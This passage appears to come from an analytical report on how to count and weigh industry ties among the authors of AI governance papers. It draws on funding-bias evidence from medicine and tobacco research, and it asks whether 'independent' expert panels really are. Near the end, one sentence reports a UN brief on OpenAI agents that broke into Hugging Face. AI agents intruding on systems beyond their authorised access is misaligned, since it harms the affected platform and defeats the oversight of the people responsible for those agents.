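Applying a detection rate for years of funding to a count of papers is an error, because a single visible year marks a paper as tied and an author may have several years of funding. If a company funded an author in each of the five years before a paper, and public records show each year with a probability of 14%, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. A second author with ties raises that chance. Because so much of the support goes to a few people, many of the missing years belong to authors whom the search has already found. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this point when they call many undetected ties redundant.

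The 14% figure also covers only funding ties. Past collaboration, the most common tie in the study, is much easier to find because it leaves a published paper. Editors may not be typical of authors either, since 34% of editors had a tie, compared with 21% of authors.

A valid correction uses a detection rate for papers, meaning the share of papers with real ties that the search identifies. If the search never reports a false tie, then:

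true rate = found rate ÷ detection rate

Ties were found in 49% of the papers. The true rate would be 54% if the detection rate, meaning the share of papers with ties that were identified as having them, were 90%, and 70% if it were 70%. The detection rate can't be below 49%, because the true rate would then exceed 100%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for these papers, so the result is most safely described as "at least 49%, by these rules".

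Searches also find false ties, usually through namesakes or wrong dates. If *e* is the share of untied papers that the search wrongly marks as tied, the formula becomes:

true rate = (found rate − *e*) ÷ (detection rate − *e*)

If a search finds ties in 30% of governance papers and detects 70% of the papers that have ties, the estimated true rate is 43%, assuming the search marks no untied papers by mistake. If it wrongly marks 5% of untied papers, the estimate falls to 38%.

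#### Measuring the detection rate for governance papers

To estimate what share of ties a search finds, the searcher needs some ties already known from another source. The *Science* version of "A Path" could supply them, since its printed note lists about 20 outside roles for ten authors. Someone who had not read the note could search for those authors' ties in the usual way and then compare the results with the note. Finding 14 of 20 roles would give a detection rate of 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The test would probably overstate the detection rate, because people tend to list the roles they declare in a journal on their websites too.

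A second method estimates the number of ties without using authors' declarations. Two people search separately for the same authors' ties. Suppose one finds 30 ties, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first searcher found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, which suggests that 30 is about 75% of the total and that there are roughly 40 ties. This works only if the searchers miss different ties. Neither will find private shareholdings or unannounced gifts, so the real total is probably above 40.

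### Counts of AI researchers

Researchers have counted industry links in technical AI work several times, and the results differ mostly because the definitions do.

Affiliations are the easiest ties to count. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They used software to sort the authors' affiliations, looking for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH", and found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022.

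Company authors alone wrote 2.68% of the papers. About a quarter had both company authors and others, which makes them the technical counterpart of governance papers written jointly by lab and university authors. Bosten and Kleinberg count any paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, but they did not look for grants or consulting by authors who list only a university.

Counts based on funding statements are lower than counts based on affiliations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding, as did 11% of those on language processing. Bosten and Kleinberg's affiliation-based figure for language processing was above 25% throughout those years, more than twice as high.

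For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) read the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each professor had ever received an award or grant from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded company fellowships during graduate study and any past job, internship or consulting role.

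| Group | Tie counted | Of those with enough information | Of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professors | Award or grant | 52% (77 of 149) | 29% |
| All professors | Any career tie | 84% (125 of 148) | 47% |
| Professors with an AI ethics paper | Award or grant | 58% (19 of 33) | 39% |
| Professors with an AI ethics paper | Any career tie | 97% (32 of 33) | 65% |

The gap between the last two columns comes from people whose web pages gave too little information. Abdalla and Abdalla leave these people out of their main figures, which probably makes the figures too high. One line on a CV can show that a professor had a company grant, but ruling one out takes a complete CV, so the people left out are more likely to have no ties than the people kept in. A count with this many unknowns should report both limits, which for awards and grants are 29% if none of the people left out had ties and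 73% if all of them did.

The 97% figure for AI ethics is the one most likely to be quoted in arguments about AI policy, and it needs the most care. It includes ties from any point in a person's career, so an internship in 2005 counts the same as a current consulting contract. It is based on 33 people at four rich universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying their results to academics in general.

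Their count of position papers is closer to the subject here. They searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary published after 2015 on AI's effects on society and found 17 articles by academics or people in industry. Ten of these, or 59%, had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. Counting papers rather than individual authors raises this figure, as does including ties from any time. One article more or less would change it by six percentage points. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* misdescribes the figure as covering papers in "top AI journals", but neither *Nature* nor *Science* is an AI journal.

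### Counts of people who advise on policy

The Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, published in July 2017, lists 329 papers on policy questions that mattered to Google, such as competition law and privacy. Google had funded the authors directly in 54% of cases and had funded an organisation they worked for or belonged to in the rest. In 66% of cases, the paper did not mention the funding.

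The list can't show how common Google funding is among policy papers, because the project included only papers with a link to Google. Calculating a rate would also require a count of papers on the same subjects without such a link.

The report uses the wrong denominator when it states that authors failed to disclose funding in 26% of cases "even when they were directly funded by Google". There were 85 such papers, which is 26% of all 329 papers but 47% of the 179 that had direct funding. The mistake understated how often Google's grantees failed to disclose, which suggests carelessness rather than malice. The report's table also has a figure of 29 that must be 19 for the totals to add up.

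#### What the authors on the list objected to

Many of the academics complained, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* answers their complaints. These complaints are a good guide to the rules that anyone counting AI governance papers will have to defend.

Daniel Solove, a law professor, objected that three of his papers were on the list because his coauthor had received a Google award in 2011. The group replied that each entry named the funded author. That is a fair answer for a database, but readers of a headline see only the number of papers.

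Annemarie Bridy was on the list because she was affiliated with a Stanford centre that Google funds. The group removed her papers after she pointed out that the post was unpaid. By that standard, Korinek and Trager would drop out of the count for *Frontier AI Regulation* if GovAI paid them nothing. Barbara van Schewick, who worked at the same Stanford centre, argued that her salary came from the law school's general budget. The group kept her on the list, reasoning that a gift to the centre frees other money. Both decisions can be defended, but a searcher needs to state the principle in advance, or people will suspect that whoever complains most persistently gets removed.

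Two former holders of Google policy fellowships argued that a small stipend from years earlier should not count as a tie. The group disagreed, because Google offers the fellowships to influence future experts. It admitted that it had wrongly linked another fellow's 2014 fellowship to a 2011 paper. It also corrected two entries for papers that had disclosed Google's support.

Google's *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research* called the count highly misleading, mainly because it included work supported by any organisation that Google had joined or donated to. Google also pointed out that the report's publisher, the Campaign for Accountability, takes money from Oracle, which was lobbying against Google, and would not name its other corporate funders. The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't change the number of undisclosed grants. People who count others'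 ties should expect readers to ask about their own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues handle this well by reporting that two of their paper's four authors belong to a university centre with funding and computing credits from Microsoft. A rule that included indirect ties would therefore count those two as well.

#### Economists after the financial crisis

A small study of economists may be the best model for counting ties in AI governance papers. In *Dangerous interconnectedness*, Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012) studied 19 prominent academics from two groups that had proposed financial reforms after the 2008 crisis. They looked up each person's links to private finance, then checked whether the economists had disclosed those links in academic papers and in the media.

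Epstein reports in *Conflicts of Interest and the Financial Crisis* that 70% of the economists studied advised private financial institutions, sat on their boards or owned significant amounts of their stock. Kwak points out in *Disclosure Rules for Economists* that few disclosed these ties even in academic papers, where they had plenty of room. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that the American Economic Association set up a committee on its disclosure standards in response to Epstein's efforts.

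The sample is so small that one person changes the rate by about five percentage points. But the study's design suits the problem because it starts from people who gave policy advice, counts each person once, and includes shares and board seats, which funding statements would not show. The high rate may not be unusual for that profession, since ProMarket cites another study in which nearly 80% of academic financial economists had worked with industry in some capacity.

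### Applying these methods to AI governance

None of the percentages above can replace the missing one, because the definitions behind them give very different results even for a single governance paper.

| Rule | Result for *Frontier AI Regulation* |
|---|---|
| A company affiliation on the title page (Bosten and Kleinberg) | The paper has a tie because it has lab authors |
| Industry funding in the acknowledgements (*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers*) | The paper has no tie |
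| Money, a job or a joint paper with company staff (Bak-Coleman and colleagues) | All eight academics have a tie once this paper counts as a joint paper |
| An award, fellowship or job at any time (Abdalla and Abdalla) | At least two of the eight |
| Advising, a board seat or significant stock (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein) | One or two of the eight, depending on what Shavit's contract covered |

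Bak-Coleman and colleagues count coauthorship with company employees as a tie. That rule doesn't work here because everyone on a lab–academic paper has by definition written with lab employees. A count of AI governance papers should therefore leave out coauthorship and count only jobs, contracts, grants, compute and shares. It also needs a separate column for foundations, which the studies of technology companies had no reason to include.

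Some findings from the social media papers are likely to carry over to governance papers. Ties will probably be concentrated in a few people, since the same names recur on governance papers and on lists of government advisers. A search of public records will almost certainly find ties that the papers leave out, though how many is harder to predict. Most of the social media papers included a statement about competing interests because their journals asked for one. Many governance papers are published where nobody asks, so their disclosure rate could be lower. But they list their lab authors on the title page, so readers at least know that a company took part.

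The choice of sample affects the count as much as the definition does. Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 35% of papers at one leading conference but on 18% of workshop papers. Someone picking famous governance papers from memory would probably choose those with the most prominent authors, and in social media research the most prominent authors had the most ties. A better sample would be every lab–academic paper cited in a fixed set of official documents, such as the California report and the discussion paper for the UK summit. It would represent what governments read, though not the whole field.

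The sample would also need to be fairly large. If 25 of 100 academics had a tie, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, and wider if many of the 100 were colleagues from the same institutes. A reader can judge a result only if it comes with the raw numbers. "Of 100 academics on 30 papers, 25 had a lab tie in the previous five years, and the papers disclosed 10 of the 25" gives an official the number of people, the period and the extent of disclosure, though it is less striking than "83% of papers".

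## Judging whether ties have shaped the advice

To judge whether ties changed what a paper recommends, a reader has to look at the recommendations, because even a perfect count of ties would not show whether they did. The reader also needs some idea of how support can affect advice and how large the effect has been in fields where researchers have measured it.

### How support can shape a paper without anyone lying

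Funding can influence a paper before the writing begins, because researchers tend to choose questions that someone will pay for. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez of Duke University described a very large drug trial that ended in 2011 with lukewarm results. The sponsor then had little interest in funding further analyses. Hernandez still had data that other companies might want, and he said a researcher in that position may drift towards questions that suit a future funder. A search for past grants would not reveal that pressure.

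Framing can matter as much as topic. David Michaels of George Washington University told the same workshop that firms hired to defend companies' products against regulation borrow the principle of "innocent until proven guilty", treating a chemical as safe until someone proves it harmful. AI policy involves a similar choice. One paper may assume that a lab can release a model unless a regulator shows it is dangerous, while another may assume that the lab must first show it is safe, and the two can give opposite advice on the same evidence. Michaels was describing paid campaigns to delay rules, but an author can also pick up a framing from years among colleagues who share it.

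Omissions are harder to notice. An author who suspects that a sponsor would dislike a proposal to tax labs can leave it out and tell themselves the paper was already too long. An author who fears losing access to a lab's models can soften a sentence in much the same way.

Funders can also affect the debate without changing anyone's mind. If a lab or foundation supports people who already agree with it, they have more time to write, and officials read more of their work.

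### What medicine and tobacco research show

Medicine has the best evidence, because different funders have paid for thousands of trials of similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers. These compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% range 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

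Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment), so sloppy methods didn't explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. This is a reason for caution with policy papers, which consist mostly of interpretation.

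A later review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), is closer to policy because it covers documents that give advice. It combined studies of guidelines, drug advisory committees, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common in documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest (95% range 1.09 to 1.44). Opinion pieces, perhaps the nearest thing to a governance paper, had the highest ratio, at 2.62, but the range was 0.91 to 7.55, so there could be no effect or a very large one. The reviewers also warned that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drug they discussed.

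Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, largely solved that problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

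Most of this effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials to favour their drugs. The effect shrank after leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. So a body of published work can mislead even if each study in it was done honestly.

*Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998) looked at what authors argued rather than what trials found. It sorted authors by their position on the safety of a class of heart drugs. Of the authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial relationships with the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Supporters were therefore the most likely to have ties, but more than a third of critics also had ties to companies whose drugs they criticised. The figures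 don't show whether the money or the opinion came first.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking. Of the 39 that called it harmless, 29 had authors with tobacco industry ties. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, an industry tie was the only factor associated with that conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

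Odds ratios can make differences sound larger than they are. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the odds ratio for favourable results was 2.9 when trials funded only by industry were compared with those with mixed funding. But the shares of favourable results were 92% and 80%, a ratio of only 1.15. The tobacco odds ratio of 88.4 is still huge, but tobacco companies had an obvious interest in the answer and, as Michaels described, a deliberate strategy of creating doubt, so their record is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary research grant.

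The closest parallel to AI governance is a study of the policy dispute over whether to promote products such as e-cigarettes as substitutes for smoking. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction* (Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, 2019) covers 826 journal articles on the question, about 60% of which were letters, editorials and other pieces without new data. Among industry-funded articles, 80.9% supported promoting these products, compared with 41.1% of the rest.

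There were enough funded articles to change which side led. Opponents led by 48.6% to 41.1% among the other articles, but supporters led by 49.2% to 41.5% when all the articles were counted. An official who counted them all would have misjudged what researchers without industry money thought.

These authors' positions differed by country as well as by funding. Among articles whose first author worked in Britain, 64.9% supported substitution, compared with 35% in the United States. That gap is three-quarters the size of the gap by funding, and some of the funding gap may reflect where the funded authors worked. Hendlin and colleagues also found that 72% of articles with drug company funding supported substitution, even though drug companies sell nicotine products that compete with e-cigarettes, so it isn't always obvious which policy a funder would want.

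### Why policy proposals differ from trials

Readers of a manufacturer's drug trial know in advance which result would suit the manufacturer. A lab's interest in regulation is much less clear, because a rule can cost it money while hurting its rivals more. Researchers who study bias in policy papers must therefore first decide what counts as a favourable conclusion, and they may disagree.

A policy paper also has no measured outcome to compare with an independent test. Oostrom could compare trials of the same drugs with different funders, but nobody has a set of papers in which matched groups of experts answered the same question about AI licensing with different funding. When authors drop a policy option from a draft, they usually leave no record of it, whereas a company that hides a bad trial may have left one in a registry.

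These differences could make bias in policy papers larger or smaller than in trials. Authors have more freedom over what to say, which should make it larger. But outsiders can notice a missing option without running an experiment, and coauthors from rival organisations may catch one another's blind spots, which could make it smaller. The ratios from medicine are best read as evidence that money can influence sincere experts, not as a percentage by which to discount a paper on AI.

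### What companies and universities study in AI

The evidence on AI mostly concerns choice of topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* searched titles and abstracts for areas where AI products already in use could do serious harm. Only 4% of papers from the five companies covered any of these areas, and the share was only slightly higher for the six universities, at 6%. In the table, each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

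| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

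The last column only partly supports the idea that companies avoid embarrassing subjects. Companies wrote much less than their share on misinformation and medicine, but more than their share on made-up facts and coding errors, which also embarrass them and which customers want fixed. The two groups were nearly in proportion on persuasion and addiction, though neither had a paper on addiction itself or on relationships with chatbots. The numbers are so small that one more company paper would noticeably change several of the ratios.

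*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) covers many more companies, drawing on over 6 million peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, from companies with at least one AI patent and from 100 leading US universities. Of the companies that published AI research, 34.5% had published on its ethical, social or legal aspects. Company research on these aspects covered fewer subjects than academic research did, with less on moral and environmental questions, and company patents seldom cited such research. A few companies published as much of this research as elite universities did.

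The two studies appear to disagree. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). Much of the difference comes from the studies' definitions. Work on making a model follow instructions reliably counts as safety and reliability research, but it may have little to do with ethics or law.

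Both studies compare authors by employer and count a professor with a lab grant as an academic, so neither can show whether grants change what professors study. The closest evidence on that is still that few social media papers about how platforms behave have company ties.

### Four questions for each recommendation

Since no study settles the matter for AI governance papers, a reader has to examine the proposals. Four questions help:

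1. Who would pay for this, in money, effort or legal risk?
2. Who would gain, apart from the public?
3. What obvious alternative is missing?
4. Do authors without the tie propose the same thing?

A recommendation deserves little suspicion if it costs the authors' employers money and outsiders support it, but a lot if it benefits the authors, leaves out a cheaper option and has no independent support. Readers can judge a recommendation this way without guessing at anyone's motives.

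#### The ten recommendations of the 2020 report

The table applies the first three questions to the recommendations by Brundage and colleagues. The entries on gains and alternatives are judgements, and another reader might fill in some of them differently.

| Recommendation | Who pays | Who else gains | Alternative missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up a task force on outside auditing and how to fund it | Left open | Auditors; labs that would pass | Audits required by law |
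| 2. Attack one's own systems to find risks ("red teaming") and share methods | Developers | Labs that already do it | Tests by outsiders whom the developer didn't choose |
| 3. Pay people who find bias and safety flaws | Developers | Outside researchers | Legal protection for people who report flaws uninvited |
| 4. Share more information about AI incidents | Developers, in embarrassment and legal risk | Other developers, who learn from it | Compulsory reporting |
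| 5. Develop requirements for records that let others trace a safety-critical system's behaviour | Developers of those systems | Companies that help write the standards | Rules written by a regulator |
| 6. Support research into how AI systems reach their outputs | Developers and research funders | Academics and labs in that field | Limits on using systems that nobody can explain |
| 7. Build, share and use tools that protect privacy during training | Developers | Developers that want sensitive data | Collecting less data |
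| 8. Build security features into AI chips, or agree how to use secure hardware | Chip makers and their customers | Chip makers, including Intel | Inspection of data centres |
| 9. Measure one project's computing power in detail | One or more labs | Outsiders who want to check labs | Reporting by every large developer |
| 10. Increase government funding for academics' computing power | Taxpayers | Academics; sellers of chips and cloud computing | A levy on labs, or access to their models and data |

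Most of the recommendations would burden developers, though seldom heavily. The ninth is hard to explain by self-interest, since it asks labs to do tedious work that mainly helps outsiders. The eighth could bring business to chip makers, and one of the report's 59 authors worked at Intel, but this is weak evidence of influence because that author appears far down a list ordered by contribution.

The pattern is clearer in the last column, where none of the ten recommendations would have a government compel a lab to do anything. The fifth comes closest, but it leaves the requirements to standards bodies working with academia and industry. This list would have suited a lab that wanted to avoid binding rules. Only the five corresponding authors answer for the whole report. Two of them worked at OpenAI, and a third did part of the work there.

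The omission also has innocent explanations. Brundage and colleagues stayed within their expertise and concentrated on measures for which their workshop had found concrete next steps. They survey other measures in the body of the report, and they add in a footnote that checking claims isn't enough without oversight from bodies such as governments. They probably wouldn't have included that footnote if they were trying to steer readers away from regulation. The omission gives officials a reason to look elsewhere for advice on compulsory measures, but it doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the list.

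The fourth question takes more work because it requires a separate search for each proposal. One useful comparison on sharing information is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which names three foundations and no lab as its funders. It also calls for companies to reveal more about what goes wrong, and it goes further by proposing that they give approved researchers records of how high-risk systems behave in use, with regulators able to demand more. This supports the aim of the fourth recommendation, but not leaving the decision to developers.

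Those authors have their own interests. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, lists the publisher O'Reilly Media as his affiliation, and copyright is among the subjects they consider neglected.

#### Public money for academics' computing

The tenth recommendation does worst on the first two questions because taxpayers would pay for it and the report's academic authors belong to the group that would benefit. In a loose parallel from medicine, one study that Cochrane reviewed in 2020 found that breast cancer guidelines with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine screening about twice as often as others. The study covered only 12 guidelines, so the difference could be due to chance.

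The wording also allows for self-interest. The stated purpose is to help academics verify industry's claims, but the recommendation doesn't limit the funding to that work, so a researcher could spend the computing time on an unrelated project. An official who accepts the argument could reserve the money for checking labs' claims, which would keep the public benefit while reducing the private benefit to researchers.

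Support from other computer scientists would add little, since they would benefit too. Support would count for more if it came from people who would never use the hardware, such as national auditors or academics whose departments compete for the same budget. If they also thought public computing was the cheapest way to check labs, the authors' stake in the answer would hardly matter.

#### The licensing proposal

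*Frontier AI Regulation* is often remembered as a call for licences, but Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as only one way to enforce safety standards. The enforcer could be an authority with the power to punish violations, or a body that licenses the release of the most capable models and possibly their development. The standards would cover four things:

- assessing a model's dangerous abilities and how well people can control it;
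- letting outside experts examine it;
- basing decisions about release on the risks found;
- watching for new risks afterwards.

The rules would burden the labs first, including those that employed some of the authors. The labs could have faced delays, inspections and refusals, which is evidence against the simple explanation that labs write rules to make their own lives easier.

But a licence can also protect a company that already has one. If meeting its conditions cost $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20%. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained using a very large amount of computing power, so most small companies would need no licence, and the burden would fall on the few trying to catch up with the leaders.

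It could also fall on developers who let anyone download their models, since the paper treats the rapid spread of models as one of the main reasons to regulate. None of the authors was from Meta, the largest company taking that approach at the time.

The paper's summary mentions the danger of overregulation but not competition or liability. Liability would make developers pay for harm after it happens rather than seek permission beforehand. Readers should check the body of a paper before treating something as missing, since this paper's warning about rules that favour industry appears only there.

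The choice of enforcement methods is reassuring, because authors whose main aim was to block competitors would have had little reason to offer an authority that punishes violations as an alternative to a licence. Such an authority would keep out fewer newcomers, since a company could start work without permission.

Licensing also has support from people without company ties. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for it in 2024, and 18 of their 25 authors declared no past or present company role. This isn't a fully independent check, because the other seven did have company roles and some of the 18 may have had foundation funding. Still, licensing clearly appeals to some people who would gain nothing from protecting OpenAI. An official could reasonably take the case for safety standards seriously and get separate advice, perhaps from a competition authority, on whether to enforce them by licence.

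### From "they have ties" to "the advice is biased"

Critics often make an argument in which each step is weaker than it sounds: the authors have ties to labs, ties tend to bias people, and so the advice is biased.

The first premise is true of only some authors. Two of the eight academics on the title page of *Frontier AI Regulation* had a tie to a lab. If those two had little say over a recommendation, a reader can learn little about it from their ties. The lab employees clearly have ties, but the title page names their employers.

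The second premise is well supported as a claim about averages. To see what an average implies for one paper, suppose favourable conclusions are *R* times as common with a tie as without one, and the tie causes the entire difference. The excess over the rate without a tie then makes up 1 − 1/*R* of tied authors' favourable conclusions.

| Evidence | *R* | Share above the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
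| Guidelines, committees, opinion pieces and reviews (Cochrane, 2020) | 1.26 | 21% |
| Overall conclusions of sponsored studies (Cochrane, 2017) | 1.34 | 25% |
| Sponsor's drug comes out best in its trial (Oostrom) | 1.7 | 42% |
| Articles for tobacco harm reduction (Hendlin and colleagues) | 1.97 | 49% |

Even under the harshest assumption about the authors, at least half of these favourable conclusions would probably have been the same without the tie. For the reviews of passive smoking, the share of favourable conclusions above the normal rate would be far higher. The argument is therefore a reason to look more closely at a tied author's advice, but it can't show that a particular recommendation is biased.

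The criticism also doesn't address which way the ties would bias the advice. Ties usually bias people towards whatever helps the funder, so the critic has to show that the advice would help the lab. People disagree about whether licensing would help labs.

#### Selection instead of influence

A lab or foundation may fund people who already held the view they argue for. Suppose 100 academics write about AI policy, and half favour licensing while half oppose it. A foundation funds 20 of the supporters, which gives each of them time to write three papers, while everyone else writes one. The supporters then produce 90 papers, 60 of them from the funded 20, and the opponents produce 50.

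An official who reads all 140 papers will find that 64% support licensing, although academics are evenly split. Every funded paper supports it, compared with 37.5% of the rest, so *R* is about 2.7. This is higher than any ratio in the table, even though the funding has not changed anyone's opinion.

Selection is also common in medicine. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their more effective drugs and to choose weaker ones for comparison. Sponsorship still had an effect after Oostrom accounted for both practices, so selection and influence can operate together, but nobody has separated their effects in AI governance.

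What an author wrote before a tie began is the best evidence of whether the tie shaped their advice. If a professor argued for licensing in 2019 and got a grant from an AI lab in 2022, the grant didn't create the opinion, though it may have discouraged the professor from reconsidering it. A change of position soon after the money arrived would be more suspicious, but people also change their minds because the technology changes.

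If funding has influenced an author, readers can use the disclosure as a reason to be careful with that author's paper. If funders have instead selected people who agree with them, an official will hear too much from one side even if every author is sincere and every disclosure is complete. The official can correct for this by looking for people whom nobody has funded to write on the subject.

#### Authors with ties on both sides

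Lab ties do not seem to push everyone towards weak regulation, since authors with ties do not mostly oppose early rules. In one paper, co-authors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, while co-authors with roles at Meta and several start-ups asked for stronger evidence first in the 2024 article.

This refutes the crude version of the argument but not the more careful claim that each author's advice suits his or her own company. A leading lab might support licensing that a start-up would oppose. But almost any position can be made to fit this claim. If a lab employee's support for regulation is read as an attempt to keep out rivals, and opposition as an attempt to save money, no advice could count as evidence against bias.

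Comparing the two example papers gives a slightly better test. Seven people signed both: Anderljung, Avin, Brundage, Hadfield, Hooker, Leung and O'Keefe. Brundage, Hadfield and O'Keefe were listed at OpenAI both times, yet the 2020 recommendations were voluntary for labs and the 2023 paper called for government enforcement. Their unchanged tie to OpenAI can't by itself explain why the advice changed.

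But OpenAI's interests may have changed. In April 2020 it had not started selling access to its models. By July 2023 it had ChatGPT and a lead to protect. More capable models had also given people better reasons to worry about safety, so either reason could explain the change in the advice.

Before opening a paper, a reader can write down which policies would help each author's company or funder, based on its public statements and what it sells. Like registering a trial in advance, this keeps the reader from fitting an explanation to the advice afterwards. Advice that matches the prediction deserves extra checking, and advice that goes against it should count in the author's favour.

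## Testing the claim that advice to governments is independent

An official who hears that advice is independent may see no need to ask who gains from it. The claim deserves its own check, starting with who made it, because a press office and a regulator can mean different things by "independent".

### Who calls the advice independent

Governance papers by lab and university authors often don't claim that their advice is independent. Both example papers name OpenAI on the title page, so readers can see that a company took part. The phrase "financially disinterested parties" in the 2020 report referred to academics in general, not to its own authors.

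Much of this information is lost before it reaches government, even if nobody hides it. A reference list normally gives a paper's title and its authors' names, but not their employers. A civil servant who sees *Frontier AI Regulation* cited in a footnote won't learn from the citation that its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The word "independent" appears more often when authors join official bodies. A European Commission press release of 1 June 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, describes a new scientific panel of "60 world-leading independent experts". At least three of them had signed the 2020 report alongside OpenAI staff: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Charlotte Stix and Yoshua Bengio. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity names the first two as panel members, and Kahl's newsletter article *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) covers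 Bengio's official posts. The members have nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

EU rules define an "independent" member as one with no current job or contract with a company that provides AI systems. Co-writing a report with lab employees six years ago is a very slight tie, and it doesn't contradict the press release.

The United Nations uses the word "independent" more loosely. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) presented a report by its own scientific panel on AI as the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of the subject. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release, credits "40 independent experts" in announcing the panel's brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

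According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it is independent because its members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. Some members come from the private sector. By that standard, someone with a lab contract could count as independent after disclosing it, but the EU would reject the same person.

### Five parts of independence

Independence is too broad to test as a whole, but a searcher can check five parts of it separately.

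| Part | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Does an organisation with a stake in the advice pay the author or the author's institute? | Grant records, CVs, declarations |
| Control of the text | Could that organisation delay, change or stop publication? | Contracts, grant terms, employers' publication rules |
| Access | Does the work depend on data, models or staff that the organisation could withdraw? | Access terms, the sources behind key facts |
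| Careers | Have the authors recently worked there, or might they soon? | CVs, from before and after the paper |
| Choice of question | Who decided what the paper would cover? | Calls for proposals, workshop agendas, the introduction |

*Frontier AI Regulation* shows how an academic can take no lab money and still sign a paper that a lab had some power to delay. The title page lists Noam Kolt only at the University of Toronto and shows no lab funding. Kolt's coauthors included employees of three large technology companies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues reported in 2025 that such companies generally require their scientists to get approval before publishing. If these three followed that practice, each could have stopped its own staff from signing, leaving the others to change the text or lose a coauthor. There is no evidence that any company asked for a change.

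The reverse also happens when a professor who has an unrestricted $100,000 gift from Google writes alone. The paper fails the funding test, but Google has no right to see the draft. For advice on a rule that every lab opposes, the professor's paper may be more independent than the joint paper. The joint paper is better evidence of what labs would accept, which an official may also want to know.

Authors can take no money or edits from labs and still depend on them for evidence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the UN panel's first report for this. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores. The panel may have had little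 choice, since outsiders produce few comparable figures, but it could have explained how it took the source of this evidence into account.

The choice of question is the hardest part to check. The UN report gives most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms of systems already in use. Tucker and colleagues note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. The same question applies to a governance paper that grew out of a workshop, because whoever wrote the agenda and the guest list influenced what the paper emphasized.

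### METR's test and the AEF-1 standard

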